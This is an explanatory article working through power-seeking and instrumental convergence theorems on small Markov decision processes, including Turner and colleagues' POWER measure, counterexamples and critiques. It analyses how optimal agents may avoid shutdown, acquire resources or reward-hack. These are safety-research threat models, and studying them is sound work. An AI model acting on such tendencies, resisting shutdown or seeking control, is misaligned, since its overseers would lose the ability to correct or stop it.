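# Small Markov decision processes as illustrations of power-seeking and incentive theorems

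## Markov decision processes, optimal policies and instrumental goals

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that pursue their goals well. Researchers in AI safety have proved several similar ones since 2016, showing that under certain conditions, most goals lead such agents to keep their options open, avoid shutdown or gain control over their surroundings. Nearly every theorem comes with a tiny environment that illustrates it, such as a diagram of a few states, a maze or a grid. Most of these environments are Markov decision processes (MDPs), a model of decision problems from optimal control. The same model underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

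### A machine with three states

An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

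An example machine has three states: Start, Running and Off. In Start, the agent can choose *continue*, which leads to Running, or *stop*, which leads to Off. Running has a single action, which leads back to Running. Off is a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave. Every transition is certain, and the agent's only choice is in Start.

A reward function defines the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. Here, Running gives a reward of 1 at every step, and Off gives a reward of 3 once, on entry. Start's reward makes no difference because the agent never returns there. Using such numbers to represent a goal requires a strong assumption, which Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis: we can think of whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single signal.

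One more ingredient settles what the agent should do. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. The agent maximises the return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0.5, *continue* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and *stop* is worth 3, so the agent should stop. With γ = 0.9, *continue* is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the agent should carry on. In general *continue* is worth 1/(1 − γ), which passes 3 when γ passes two thirds. The machine and its rewards are the same in both calculations; only the agent's patience differs.

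Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.9 then plans as if it expected about ten more steps. An agent with γ = 0.5 plans as if it expected about two, so taking the 3 is sensible for it. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite, even if the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

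Very high values of γ can also cause problems. Murphy gives the example of a column of five cells with a terminal cell at each end, where only the bottom one gives a reward. At γ = 0, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer either direction, because neither move gives an immediate reward. At γ = 1, it also has no preference, because it can go up, turn round and collect the same reward later. At γ = 0.9, the agent goes straight down, because that is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth about 0.73.

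A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy and may have several. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, the agent chooses between a loop with rewards of 1 and then 0 and a loop with rewards of 0 and then 2. The first is better at γ = 0 and the second at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 they have equal value, so both policies are optimal.

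In the three-state machine, the agent collects the reward for Off only once. This matters later because authors treat terminal states differently. Collecting the reward once fits Sutton and Barto's convention, in which a terminal state generates only zero reward after the agent has entered it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the source of the best-known power-seeking theorem, a terminal state has a reward like any other state, and the agent collects it at every step forever. Under that convention, Off yields 3 per step against 1 from Running, so *stop* is optimal at every γ, including zero.

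The difference is larger when we consider many goals. Suppose we draw the rewards for Running and Off independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and set γ = 0.9. If Off gives its reward once, *stop* is optimal only when Off's reward is more than ten times Running's, so *continue* is optimal for 95% of draws. If Off gives its reward at every step, *continue* is optimal for 50% of draws. Turner and colleagues use the second model, so a tendency to avoid shutdown there cannot come from the loss of future reward. It has to come from the agent having a larger choice of places to go if it stays on, which this machine does not provide.

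### Planning and learning

Anyone who knows all the transitions and rewards can compute an optimal policy without the agent ever acting. A common method is value iteration. It begins with a guess for the value of every state, say zero, and then sweeps through the states again and again, replacing each value by

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, R(s′) is the reward on arrival, and the V on the right is the estimate from the previous sweep. In words: take the action with the best sum of next reward and discounted value of wherever it leads. The value of Off stays at zero, because nothing follows it. For the choice in Start, the sweeps give these estimates:

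| Sweep | *stop* | *continue*, γ = 0.5 | *continue*, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.875 | 3.439 |
| Limit | 3 | 2 | 10 |

At γ = 0.9, the wrong action has the higher estimated value for the first three sweeps, and the right action has the higher value on the fourth. Murphy notes that every sweep shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so the method converges whenever γ is below 1.

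Murphy calls this sort of calculation planning and reserves "learning" for methods that work only from samples, in which the agent acts, observes the next state and the reward, and adjusts. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this type, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. Given enough experience of every action, it can also find the optimal policy in a small MDP.

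This can go wrong even in the three-state machine. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the agent tries *stop* first, receiving 3. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will stop every time from then on and never learn that *continue* is worth 10. The usual remedy is to make the agent sometimes act at random. If it does so one time in ten, it will pick *continue* in about one episode in twenty, where an episode is one run from Start to the end.

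A second problem is that Running never ends, so the experimenter has to cut each episode off. If the cutoff comes after three steps and the program treats it as a true ending, *continue* returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training will then favour *stop*, which is optimal for the shortened task but not for the one in the diagram.

Optimal policies are also hard to learn in large environments because there are so many states. Sutton and Barto estimate that backgammon has about 10²⁰, far too many for a table, so a learning program has to approximate. They say of learning an optimal policy that "in practice this rarely happens". A program can still perform well without one. Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, played with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto think it possible that it made bad decisions in a large fraction of all positions, ones that never came up against experts. This makes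 it harder to apply theorems about optimal policies to trained agents, because the states that interest safety researchers, such as a chance to disable an off switch, may be ones that training seldom visits.

A learned policy can fail to maximize its reward function. It can also earn high reward while doing something its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. A trained policy may also come to pursue something other than its training reward, a possibility that matters most for the theorems that don't assume optimal policies.

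Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal version of "highly intelligent agents" and leave to future work how their results apply to learned policies.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea behind the theorems predates them. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The drives he listed include self-improvement, protecting the system's goals from modification, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

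Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the case for self-protection to a chess example. A machine that is off plays no chess, so a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. This argument holds in the three-state machine at γ = 0.9 but fails at γ = 0.5 with the same rewards.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual wording and its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, whereas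 people can have convergent reasons to do something, such as filing their tax returns, without having a drive to do it.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis has more qualifications than its popular versions. The argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's final goal extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own, and a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken the resources. Bostrom also warned that convergence does not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a clever agent may pursue a familiar intermediate goal by means nobody has thought of.

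Many people were unpersuaded. Omohundro recalled listeners who stood up at his lectures, red in the face. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes a more considered objection. It argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so it makes no sense to suppose that more computing power would lead the program to pursue those goals by acting on the outside world.

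In MDP terms, the objection is correct if the states are board positions and the actions are legal moves, because no reward function then makes it optimal to guard the power cable. Omohundro's argument applies only if "off" is a state and some action affects whether the agent ends up there. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which model fits a given system. No theorem can settle that, but proving one requires stating the model explicitly.

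Others attribute the whole worry to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into machines. Turner and colleagues cite this dispute as their reason for wanting a formal theory; a proof could replace intuitions about machines' motives with a checkable statement. They trace the tendency to seek power to symmetries in an environment's graph.

It also offered a possible way to make vague terms like "a wide range" of goals and "many" agents precise. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more precise paraphrase, in which a rational agent with randomly generated final goals will be more likely than not to pursue the intermediate goal in question. This is a claim about a proportion, like the 95% and 50% above, and the proportion depends on the environment and on how the goals are drawn.

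It seems that no one has yet proved the thesis in its general form. Tarsney discusses two recent critics, the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad. Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent but does not count power among them, and Thorstad argues that the existing theorems do not establish what they are claimed to establish. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim about power but agrees that the theorems from reinforcement learning rest on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals (a discounted sum of rewards) and the situations it faces. Small environments are useful here because a reader can see on a diagram exactly what a theorem assumes.

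### Worked examples, computed runs and training runs

A small environment can accompany a theorem in three ways, and papers do not always make clear which one they are using.

Worked examples, such as the choice between *continue* and *stop* or the diagram Turner and colleagues use to introduce their measure of power, are small enough to solve by hand. Readers can check every step and change a number or an arrow to see the effect.

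In a computed run, a program does the same work on a larger scale. It might apply value iteration to a gridworld, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time, and repeat the calculation for thousands of reward functions. The program calculates optimal behaviour in that environment rather than learning it from experience. Its results are subject to rounding error and, if it samples reward functions, sampling error.

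A training run puts a learning algorithm into the environment and measures what it does afterwards. The result depends on the environment, but also on the algorithm, the amount of exploration and the point at which episodes end, as the failures above illustrate. It also depends on chance. Murphy cautions that reinforcement learning results can vary so much from run to run that it is hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment. Avoidance of the off switch in one training run is therefore weaker evidence than the same behaviour across many runs.

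A worked example or a computed run can check the theorem's assumptions, measure the size of the effect, or only supply a persuasive picture, and readers should ask which it does. For a training run, they should ask whether the learned behaviour matches what the theorem implies for optimal policies, and whether it does so for the reason the theorem gives.

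## The power-seeking theorem worked through on a small diagram

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gave an earlier formal version of Omohundro's argument. In its model, agents widen their options by collecting resources, and the toy environment is a universe of bits. Turner's theory has no separate notion of a resource, only states and the arrows between them.

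### Resources in a universe of bits

The universe in this model consists of separate regions. At every step the agent picks an action in each region, and the resources it has put there determine which actions it can pick. Actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent scores each region separately and cares only about the total score of the final state. If a region's score is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region.

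The main theorem concerns a region of this kind that contains a "cheap lunch", meaning a series of actions that yields at least as many resources as it uses, such as building solar panels. If these resources allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

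In the toy universe, each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, uses one unit. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions may count for more.

Suppose region A has two bits, both 0, and region B has two bits to which the agent is indifferent. If the agent leaves B alone, it must burn one of A's bits to flip the other, and it ends with a single 1. If it burns both of B's bits, it can flip both of A's and end with two 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that, if there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in a region to which it is indifferent. An agent that cares about B doesn't preserve its original pattern either, because it turns what it can into 1s and burns nearly everything else.

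The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is more useful for answering particular objections. In the model, the far greater supply of energy in space is not enough to make a powerful AI system leave humans alone, as some people argue it would. They would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields.

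The model handles shutdown less well because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. It cannot die unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as one that removes all its useful actions when certain regions enter certain states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such additions somewhat ad hoc. Resources are useful by construction, since having more of them can only add to the available actions. In an MDP, the arrows have to represent both shutdown and resources. Shutdown is a state whose only arrow leads back to itself, and a resource is whatever leads to states with more onward paths.

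### A diagram with three ways to go

Turner and colleagues introduce their theory on a diagram in which the agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state. In slightly simplified form, it has these arrows:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | L1, R1 or Terminal |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |
| Terminal | Terminal |

Every move is deterministic. The two sides differ by a single arrow, which lets the agent stay in R2 indefinitely, whereas from L2 it has to go back to L1. Most people would probably say that the right side gives the agent more control than the left, and that the left gives more than Terminal. A good definition of power should reproduce that ranking. Whether agents tend to go where they have more power is a separate question that needs a proof.

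The diagram has no rewards yet. To compare goals, Turner and colleagues first use visit distributions to describe what the agent can do regardless of its goal. A visit distribution gives how often the agent is in each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted by γ. If the agent starts in L1 and stays there, L1 receives 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. If it alternates between L1 and L2, L1 receives 1/(1 − γ²), about 5.3, and L2 receives γ/(1 − γ²), about 4.7. The total is 10 under any policy, and the arrows determine how the agent can divide it among the states.

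L1 has these two visit distributions and Terminal has one. R1 has three, because the agent can stay, alternate, or move to R2 and remain there. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of visits times reward, so an optimal policy is one whose visit distribution gives the highest total for the given reward function.

A visit distribution is "dominated" if it is never strictly best for any goal. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated because if R1 has the higher reward, the agent should stay there, and if R2 does, it should move there and stay. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), the first version of the paper, compares this to taking half chocolate and half bananas, which is never strictly better than taking only the one you like more. On the left, alternating is not dominated, since it is the only way to keep collecting the reward in L2.

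### Three values of POWER

Turner takes power to mean the ability to achieve goals in general. A natural way to measure a state's power is to draw many reward functions, compute the state's optimal value under each, and average the results. If we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average optimal value of R1 is 6.5 at γ = 0.9 and 66.5 at γ = 0.99.

These numbers have two defects as a measure of power. They grow without limit as γ approaches 1, and they include the reward of the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. POWER corrects for both:

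POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the optimal value, R(s) is the reward of the current state, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent cannot influence. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the sum into an average reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the formula breaks down, POWER is defined as the limit as γ approaches that value.

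POWER is easy to calculate by hand for all three states. In Terminal, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward is drawn from a uniform distribution with mean 1/2, so POWER is 1/2 at every γ.

Starting in R1, the agent chooses whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward and stays there. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 at every γ.

L1 takes one more step. If L1 has the higher reward, the agent stays and collects it every time. If L2 does, the agent alternates, collecting L2's reward on odd steps and L1's on even steps. Both cases fit one description: on odd steps the agent gets the larger of the two rewards, and on even steps it gets L1's. The averages are 2/3 and 1/2. Each even step has γ times the weight of the odd step before it, so

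POWER(L1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

| State | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L1 | 0.652 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| R1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The ranking matches the intuitive one. The gap between left and right is small when γ is small, because L1 and R1 offer the same choice on the next step and differ only afterwards.

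With uniform rewards, the lowest possible POWER is 1/2, and Turner proves that a state has this minimum exactly when it has only one visit distribution. Terminal's POWER is 1/2, although Turner writes that a deactivated agent has no power. POWER is highest at a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and then stay there, which would give 6/7 in an environment with six states.

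Turner also checked the definition on cases where intuition is less clear. One case compares choosing between two lasting states now with choosing among three after waiting one step. With uniform rewards, the immediate choice has a POWER of 2/3. The delayed choice has a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is greater only if the agent is patient enough that γ is above 2/3. The measure therefore depends on the agent's patience as well as the environment.

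Turner reports that the definition was "consistent with intuitions for all toy MDPs examined", but also says that nobody could calculate POWER for a non-trivial environment. The agreement gives the definition some support, but the same person chose the definition and the test cases, and a measure that matches intuition on six states could fail to do so on six million. The post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* objects that parts of the formalisation do not match the intuitive concepts very well. Its author would not mind this in pure mathematics, but the paper aims to learn about future AI systems, which makes the link between the definitions and the world much more important. POWER also assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy, which favours states whose best options are hard to discover.

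### How often each direction is optimal

A state's POWER is how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over goals. An action's optimality probability is the probability that the action is optimal when we draw the reward function at random. High POWER does not guarantee high optimality probability, as Turner explained in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, so most agents will not necessarily visit a high-POWER state.

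When γ is close to 0, only the next state's reward matters. L1, R1 and Terminal each have the highest reward of the three in a third of draws, so the three actions are equally likely to be optimal. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters. Going right is then worth the larger of the rewards in R1 and R2, and Terminal is worth its own reward. Going left is worth the average of L1's reward and the larger of the two left-hand rewards. Right is therefore optimal with probability 47%, left with 29% and Terminal with 24%.

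These numbers are sensitive to a change in one arrow. If the agent could also stay in L2, the two sides would be identical, and the probabilities would be 40%, 40% and 20%. Turner's first version shows that if every non-dominated path ends in a state where the agent stays for good, then at γ = 1 the probability of ending in a given set of such states is that set's share of the total. The modified diagram has five such states, two on each side plus Terminal. If there were a hundred and only one was a shutdown state, shutdown would be optimal for 1% of goals.

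Turner also linked optimality probability to the agent's patience, γ. When rewards are independent, identically distributed and continuous, there is a point along the agent's route where one action is optimal more often than another exactly when some path's probability of being optimal changes with γ. The move from equal thirds to 47%, 29% and 24% is such a change. This kind of instrumental convergence cannot occur in an environment where greater patience never changes the best policy for any goal.

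These percentages all assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. One fair objection is that nobody designs goals this way. Turner accepted that the first version relied heavily on this assumption, because a suitably tailored distribution can make any part of an environment look instrumentally convergent.

### Swapping left and right

The published version replaces this assumption with a count. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that result from reassigning its values among the states. With six states and six different rewards, an orbit has 720 members. Turner and colleagues say that a statement such as "right is better than left" holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make right strictly better as make left strictly better. The same definition works for a probability distribution over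 reward functions, whose orbit consists of the distributions that result from relabelling the states.

The proof that right beats left in this sense uses a swap. It starts with a reward function that favours left, such as one that gives L1 a reward of 0.2, L2 1, R1 0.5 and R2 0.3. At γ = 1, the agent can average 0.6 on the left by alternating between L1 and L2, and 0.5 on the right by staying in R1.

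Swapping L1's reward with R1's and L2's with R2's gives the right side rewards of 0.2 and 1, and the left side 0.5 and 0.3. The agent could average 0.6 on the right by alternating, as it did on the left before the swap, but it can average 1 by staying in R2. The best it can average on the left is 0.5, so the swapped reward function favours right.

The numbers don't matter to the argument, which has four links:

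1. After the swap, going right is worth at least as much as going left was before, because the agent can copy on the right anything it could do on the left.
2. Before the swap, going left was worth more than going right, by assumption.
3. Before the swap, going right was worth at least as much as going left is now, for the same reason as in the first step.
4. So after the swap, going right is worth more than going left.

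Each reward function that favours left thus has a partner in the same orbit that favours right. Swapping twice restores the original, so two different reward functions can't share a partner. Every orbit therefore has at least as many reward functions that favour right as favour left, for any value of γ.

The pairing does not work in reverse, and a small orbit makes this visible. Suppose two states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. There are six ways to place both 1s on the two sides, with these long-run averages:

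| States with reward 1 | Left | Right | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| R1 and R2 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| L1 and R1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| L1 and R2 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| L2 and R1 | 0.5 | 1 | Right |
| L2 and R2 | 0.5 | 1 | Right |

Right is better in three placements and left in one. The swap turns the placement where left is better into the one with both 1s on the right. It turns the placement on L2 and R1 into a tie and leaves the placement on L2 and R2 unchanged, so it pairs neither of these with a placement where left is better. In the other nine members of the orbit, at least one 1 is on Start or Terminal, and each side is better equally often.

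"Most" here means at least half of the orbit members for which one action is strictly better, and the definition does not give the size of any majority. Even an equal split satisfies it. If only one state has a reward of 1, for example, right is better when that state is R1 or R2, and left is better when it is L1 or L2. The guarantee is stronger for independent and identically distributed rewards. Relabelling the states leaves such a distribution unchanged, so its orbit has a single member, for which the inequality must hold. In this diagram it holds strictly, as with the 47% and 29% above.

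A real goal is not a random member of its orbit either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find the members of the orbit that don't reward bad forms of power-seeking. This is plausible, but it is a claim about designers, and the counting argument does not establish it.

### The four main results

The general results replace "left" and "right" with any two parts of an environment that are related in the same way. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some swap of states turns every member of the smaller set into a member of the larger one. A 1-cycle is a state where the agent can stay forever, such as L1, R1, R2 or Terminal. All four results in the table hold for "most" goals, as defined by the orbit count.

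| Result | Claim | Conditions | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | State s has at least as much POWER as state s′ | The visit distributions from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from s′ | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9 | Action a leads to at least as much POWER as action a′, and is at least as likely to be optimal | What the agent can do after a contains a copy of what it can do after a′. For POWER, it cannot return to its present state after a′. For optimality, it can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking those actions now | Any value from 0 to 1 |
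| Theorem 6.13 | The agent is at least as likely to end up in one set of long-run patterns as in another | The larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares a state with any other non-dominated pattern | 1 only |
| Corollary 6.14 | The agent is at least as likely to end up outside a given 1-cycle as in it | The agent can reach at least one other 1-cycle | 1 only |

A reader can check every condition in the table by tracing arrows on the diagram. For Proposition 6.9, let a be *right* and a′ be *left*. The right side contains a copy of the left, since each arrow on the left has a counterpart on the right. No arrow leads back to Start, and each side's pair of states can be reached only by choosing that side. The proposition therefore applies, so going right tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal at every level of patience. The proposition also applies when either side is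 compared with Terminal, because staying in L1 or R1 is a copy of staying in Terminal.

Theorem 6.13 is about where the agent ends up. At γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward per step, so the rewards it collects on the way don't count. The non-dominated long-run patterns from Start are staying in Terminal, staying in L1, alternating between L1 and L2, staying in R1 and staying in R2. The theorem lets us conclude that most goals send the agent to the pair R1 and R2 at least as often as to Terminal. We cannot use it to compare staying in L1 with staying in R1 or R2, because L1 also appears in the alternating pattern and the theorem's condition requires us to take both left-hand patterns together.

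This condition is easier to satisfy in a large environment than the one in Proposition 6.9, because only the places where the agent can settle need to match, not the options it has before then. However, the result applies only when γ = 1, which excludes any agent that discounts the future.

Corollary 6.14, the result about shutdown, applies to every 1-cycle, not only to terminal states. With uniform rewards at γ = 1, the agent settles in Terminal for about 24% of goals and in R1 for exactly the same share. An agent that tends not to settle in R1 may still pass through it on the way to R2. But Terminal has no exit, so an agent can end up elsewhere only if it never enters Terminal. Shutdown avoidance therefore follows from the corollary combined with the lack of an exit.

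### Pac-Man without a score

Turner and colleagues illustrate the results for γ = 1 with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In their picture, a ghost is just to Pac-Man's left and the way to the right is open. They keep the game's rules but leave out its score, so a reward function can assign any number to any screen. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position.

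Each possible final screen is therefore a separate 1-cycle. Moving into the ghost leads to one of them, while moving away keeps many others within reach. Any reward function that favours immediate death can be paired with one that gives the same high reward to a later final screen and so favours moving away. Most reward functions therefore favour survival for now. In the first version, Turner made the same argument about prolonging a game of noughts and crosses.

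The Pac-Man argument involves no trained player or computed policy. It uses only one fact about the game's structure, that staying alive keeps more final states available, so it carries over easily to other games but can support only limited conclusions. The agent in the argument may move away from a ghost because its reward function favours a different game-over screen, not because it is trying to keep playing, and then walk into another ghost to reach that screen. A player who wants points has a more ordinary reason to survive, since it can't eat more dots after dying. Observing a trained player avoid ghosts would therefore not confirm the theorem, because the usual score already explains the behaviour.

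### POWER and empowerment

Researchers already had a measure of an agent's control over its future. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's choice of actions, S is the later sensor state, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. The maximum measures the agent's potential influence, whether or not the agent behaves in the way that achieves that maximum.

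In a deterministic environment, the definition of empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) sets out the proof, crediting Salge and colleagues with the result. From a known starting state, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one final state. The agent can therefore pick one sequence for each reachable state and choose among these sequences with equal probability. This yields the logarithm above, and no other way of choosing yields a higher value.

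In the left–right diagram, an agent starting from L1 can be in L1 or L2 after any number of steps, and one starting from R1 can be in R1 or R2. L1 and R1 therefore both have an empowerment of one bit at every horizon. But the agent can stay in R2 and not in L2, which affects how much reward it can collect from each. For a far-sighted agent, POWER is 0.583 at L1 and 0.667 at R1 because it accounts for this difference. Turner criticizes reachability measures in general for counting the states an agent can reach and ignoring how often it can be in them.

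Turner and colleagues use three small diagrams to show how POWER differs from empowerment. In one, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value, while POWER does. The other two have equal empowerment at every horizon. In both, the agent passes through black states and later reaches red ones. If one particular black state and one particular red state each have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the agent can collect both rewards in the first diagram of the pair, where it can choose its black and red states independently, but not in the second. By Proposition 6.6, POWER is at least as high in the first diagram as in the second for most distributions of rewards, and strictly higher when rewards are independent and identically distributed and γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

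The pair is a good counterexample to the standard definition of empowerment, though perhaps not to the idea behind it. Turner and colleagues suggest that considering the agent's influence over whole sequences of states could repair the measure. They prefer POWER for MDPs because its definition uses optimal value.

Their other objection, that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, seems weaker given that POWER requires a discount factor and a distribution of rewards. The discount factor is already part of the agent's decision problem, but someone has to choose the distribution before POWER has a value. Empowerment requires no goals, and because it is defined in terms of sensors, it also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. The MDPs in these theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state, and Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks don't meet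 this assumption.

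## Small environments where the theorem fails or reverses

A diagram that meets a theorem's conditions can illustrate the theorem but adds no support, since the proof already covers that case. A single counterexample, however, can refute a general claim. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues refute the claim that optimal policies tend to seek POWER by definition, using an environment where the option with more POWER is a detour for most goals.

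### More POWER, fewer goals

The agent starts in s₁ and can go north to s₂ or north-east to s₃. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, POWER is 3/4 at s₂ and 2/3 at s₃. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going north-east for 2/3. The following arrows produce all four numbers:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| s₁ | s₂ (north) or s₃ (north-east) |
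| s₂ | s₂ or s₃ |
| s₃ | s₃ or s₄ |
| s₄ | s₄ |

A patient agent at s₂ can settle in whichever of s₂, s₃ and s₄ has the highest reward, and the largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4. At s₃ it can settle in only two states, so the average is 2/3.

Going north is optimal only if s₂ has the highest reward of the three. Otherwise the agent will end up in s₃ or s₄ whichever way it goes, and going north gets it there one step later. Suppose the rewards of s₂, s₃ and s₄ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Going north-east yields 0.5 and then 0.9 forever, while going north yields 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.9 forever, which is 0.7 less in total. Each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going north is optimal for a third of goals.

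The loss from going north affects the two measures differently. Going north brings a gain at every step forever if s₂ is best, and a single loss otherwise. For a far-sighted agent, POWER is an average reward per step, so the single loss vanishes and the permanent gain remains. Optimality probability depends only on which action is better, so a small loss counts as much as a permanent gain. Turner and colleagues describe this as a difference between the mean of optimal value, which determines POWER, and something like its median.

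For these arrows, the reversal occurs at every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. POWER is 2/3 + γ(1 + γ)/24 at s₂ and 2/3 at s₃, and north is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/6.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER at s₂ | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| POWER at s₃ | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Probability that north is optimal | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.350 | 0.333 |

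As the agent becomes more patient, north gives it more POWER and is optimal less often.

Proposition 6.9 does not rule this out, because its proof requires a swap, a renaming that restores the original when repeated. Renaming s₃ as s₂ and s₄ as s₃ turns every plan that starts north-east into a plan that starts north, with one north plan left over, but this renaming is a shift along the row, not a swap. If we place three different rewards on s₂, s₃ and s₄ in all six orders, a sufficiently patient agent goes north in two of them and north-east in four.

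Turner and colleagues offer a simpler rule for γ = 1. It applies to forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. North and north-east do not form a fork, because both lead to s₃ and s₄. Turner and colleagues say forks seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

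### A one-way street

Ofer, a commenter who debated the theorems with Turner online, proposed an even simpler counterexample. It has five states in a row. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move to the next, and it can never go back. The fifth state is terminal and represents shutdown.

For a patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the numbers are:

| State | POWER | Share of goals for which moving on is optimal |
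|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | none |

Staying put always preserves more POWER, since every move gives up a place to settle. But an agent in state 1 should stay only if state 1 has the highest reward of all five. In the first three states, moving is therefore optimal for most goals, even though it loses POWER. According to the paper's abstract, optimal policies tend to seek power in environments with certain symmetries, and Ofer wanted to know which requirement this street violates.

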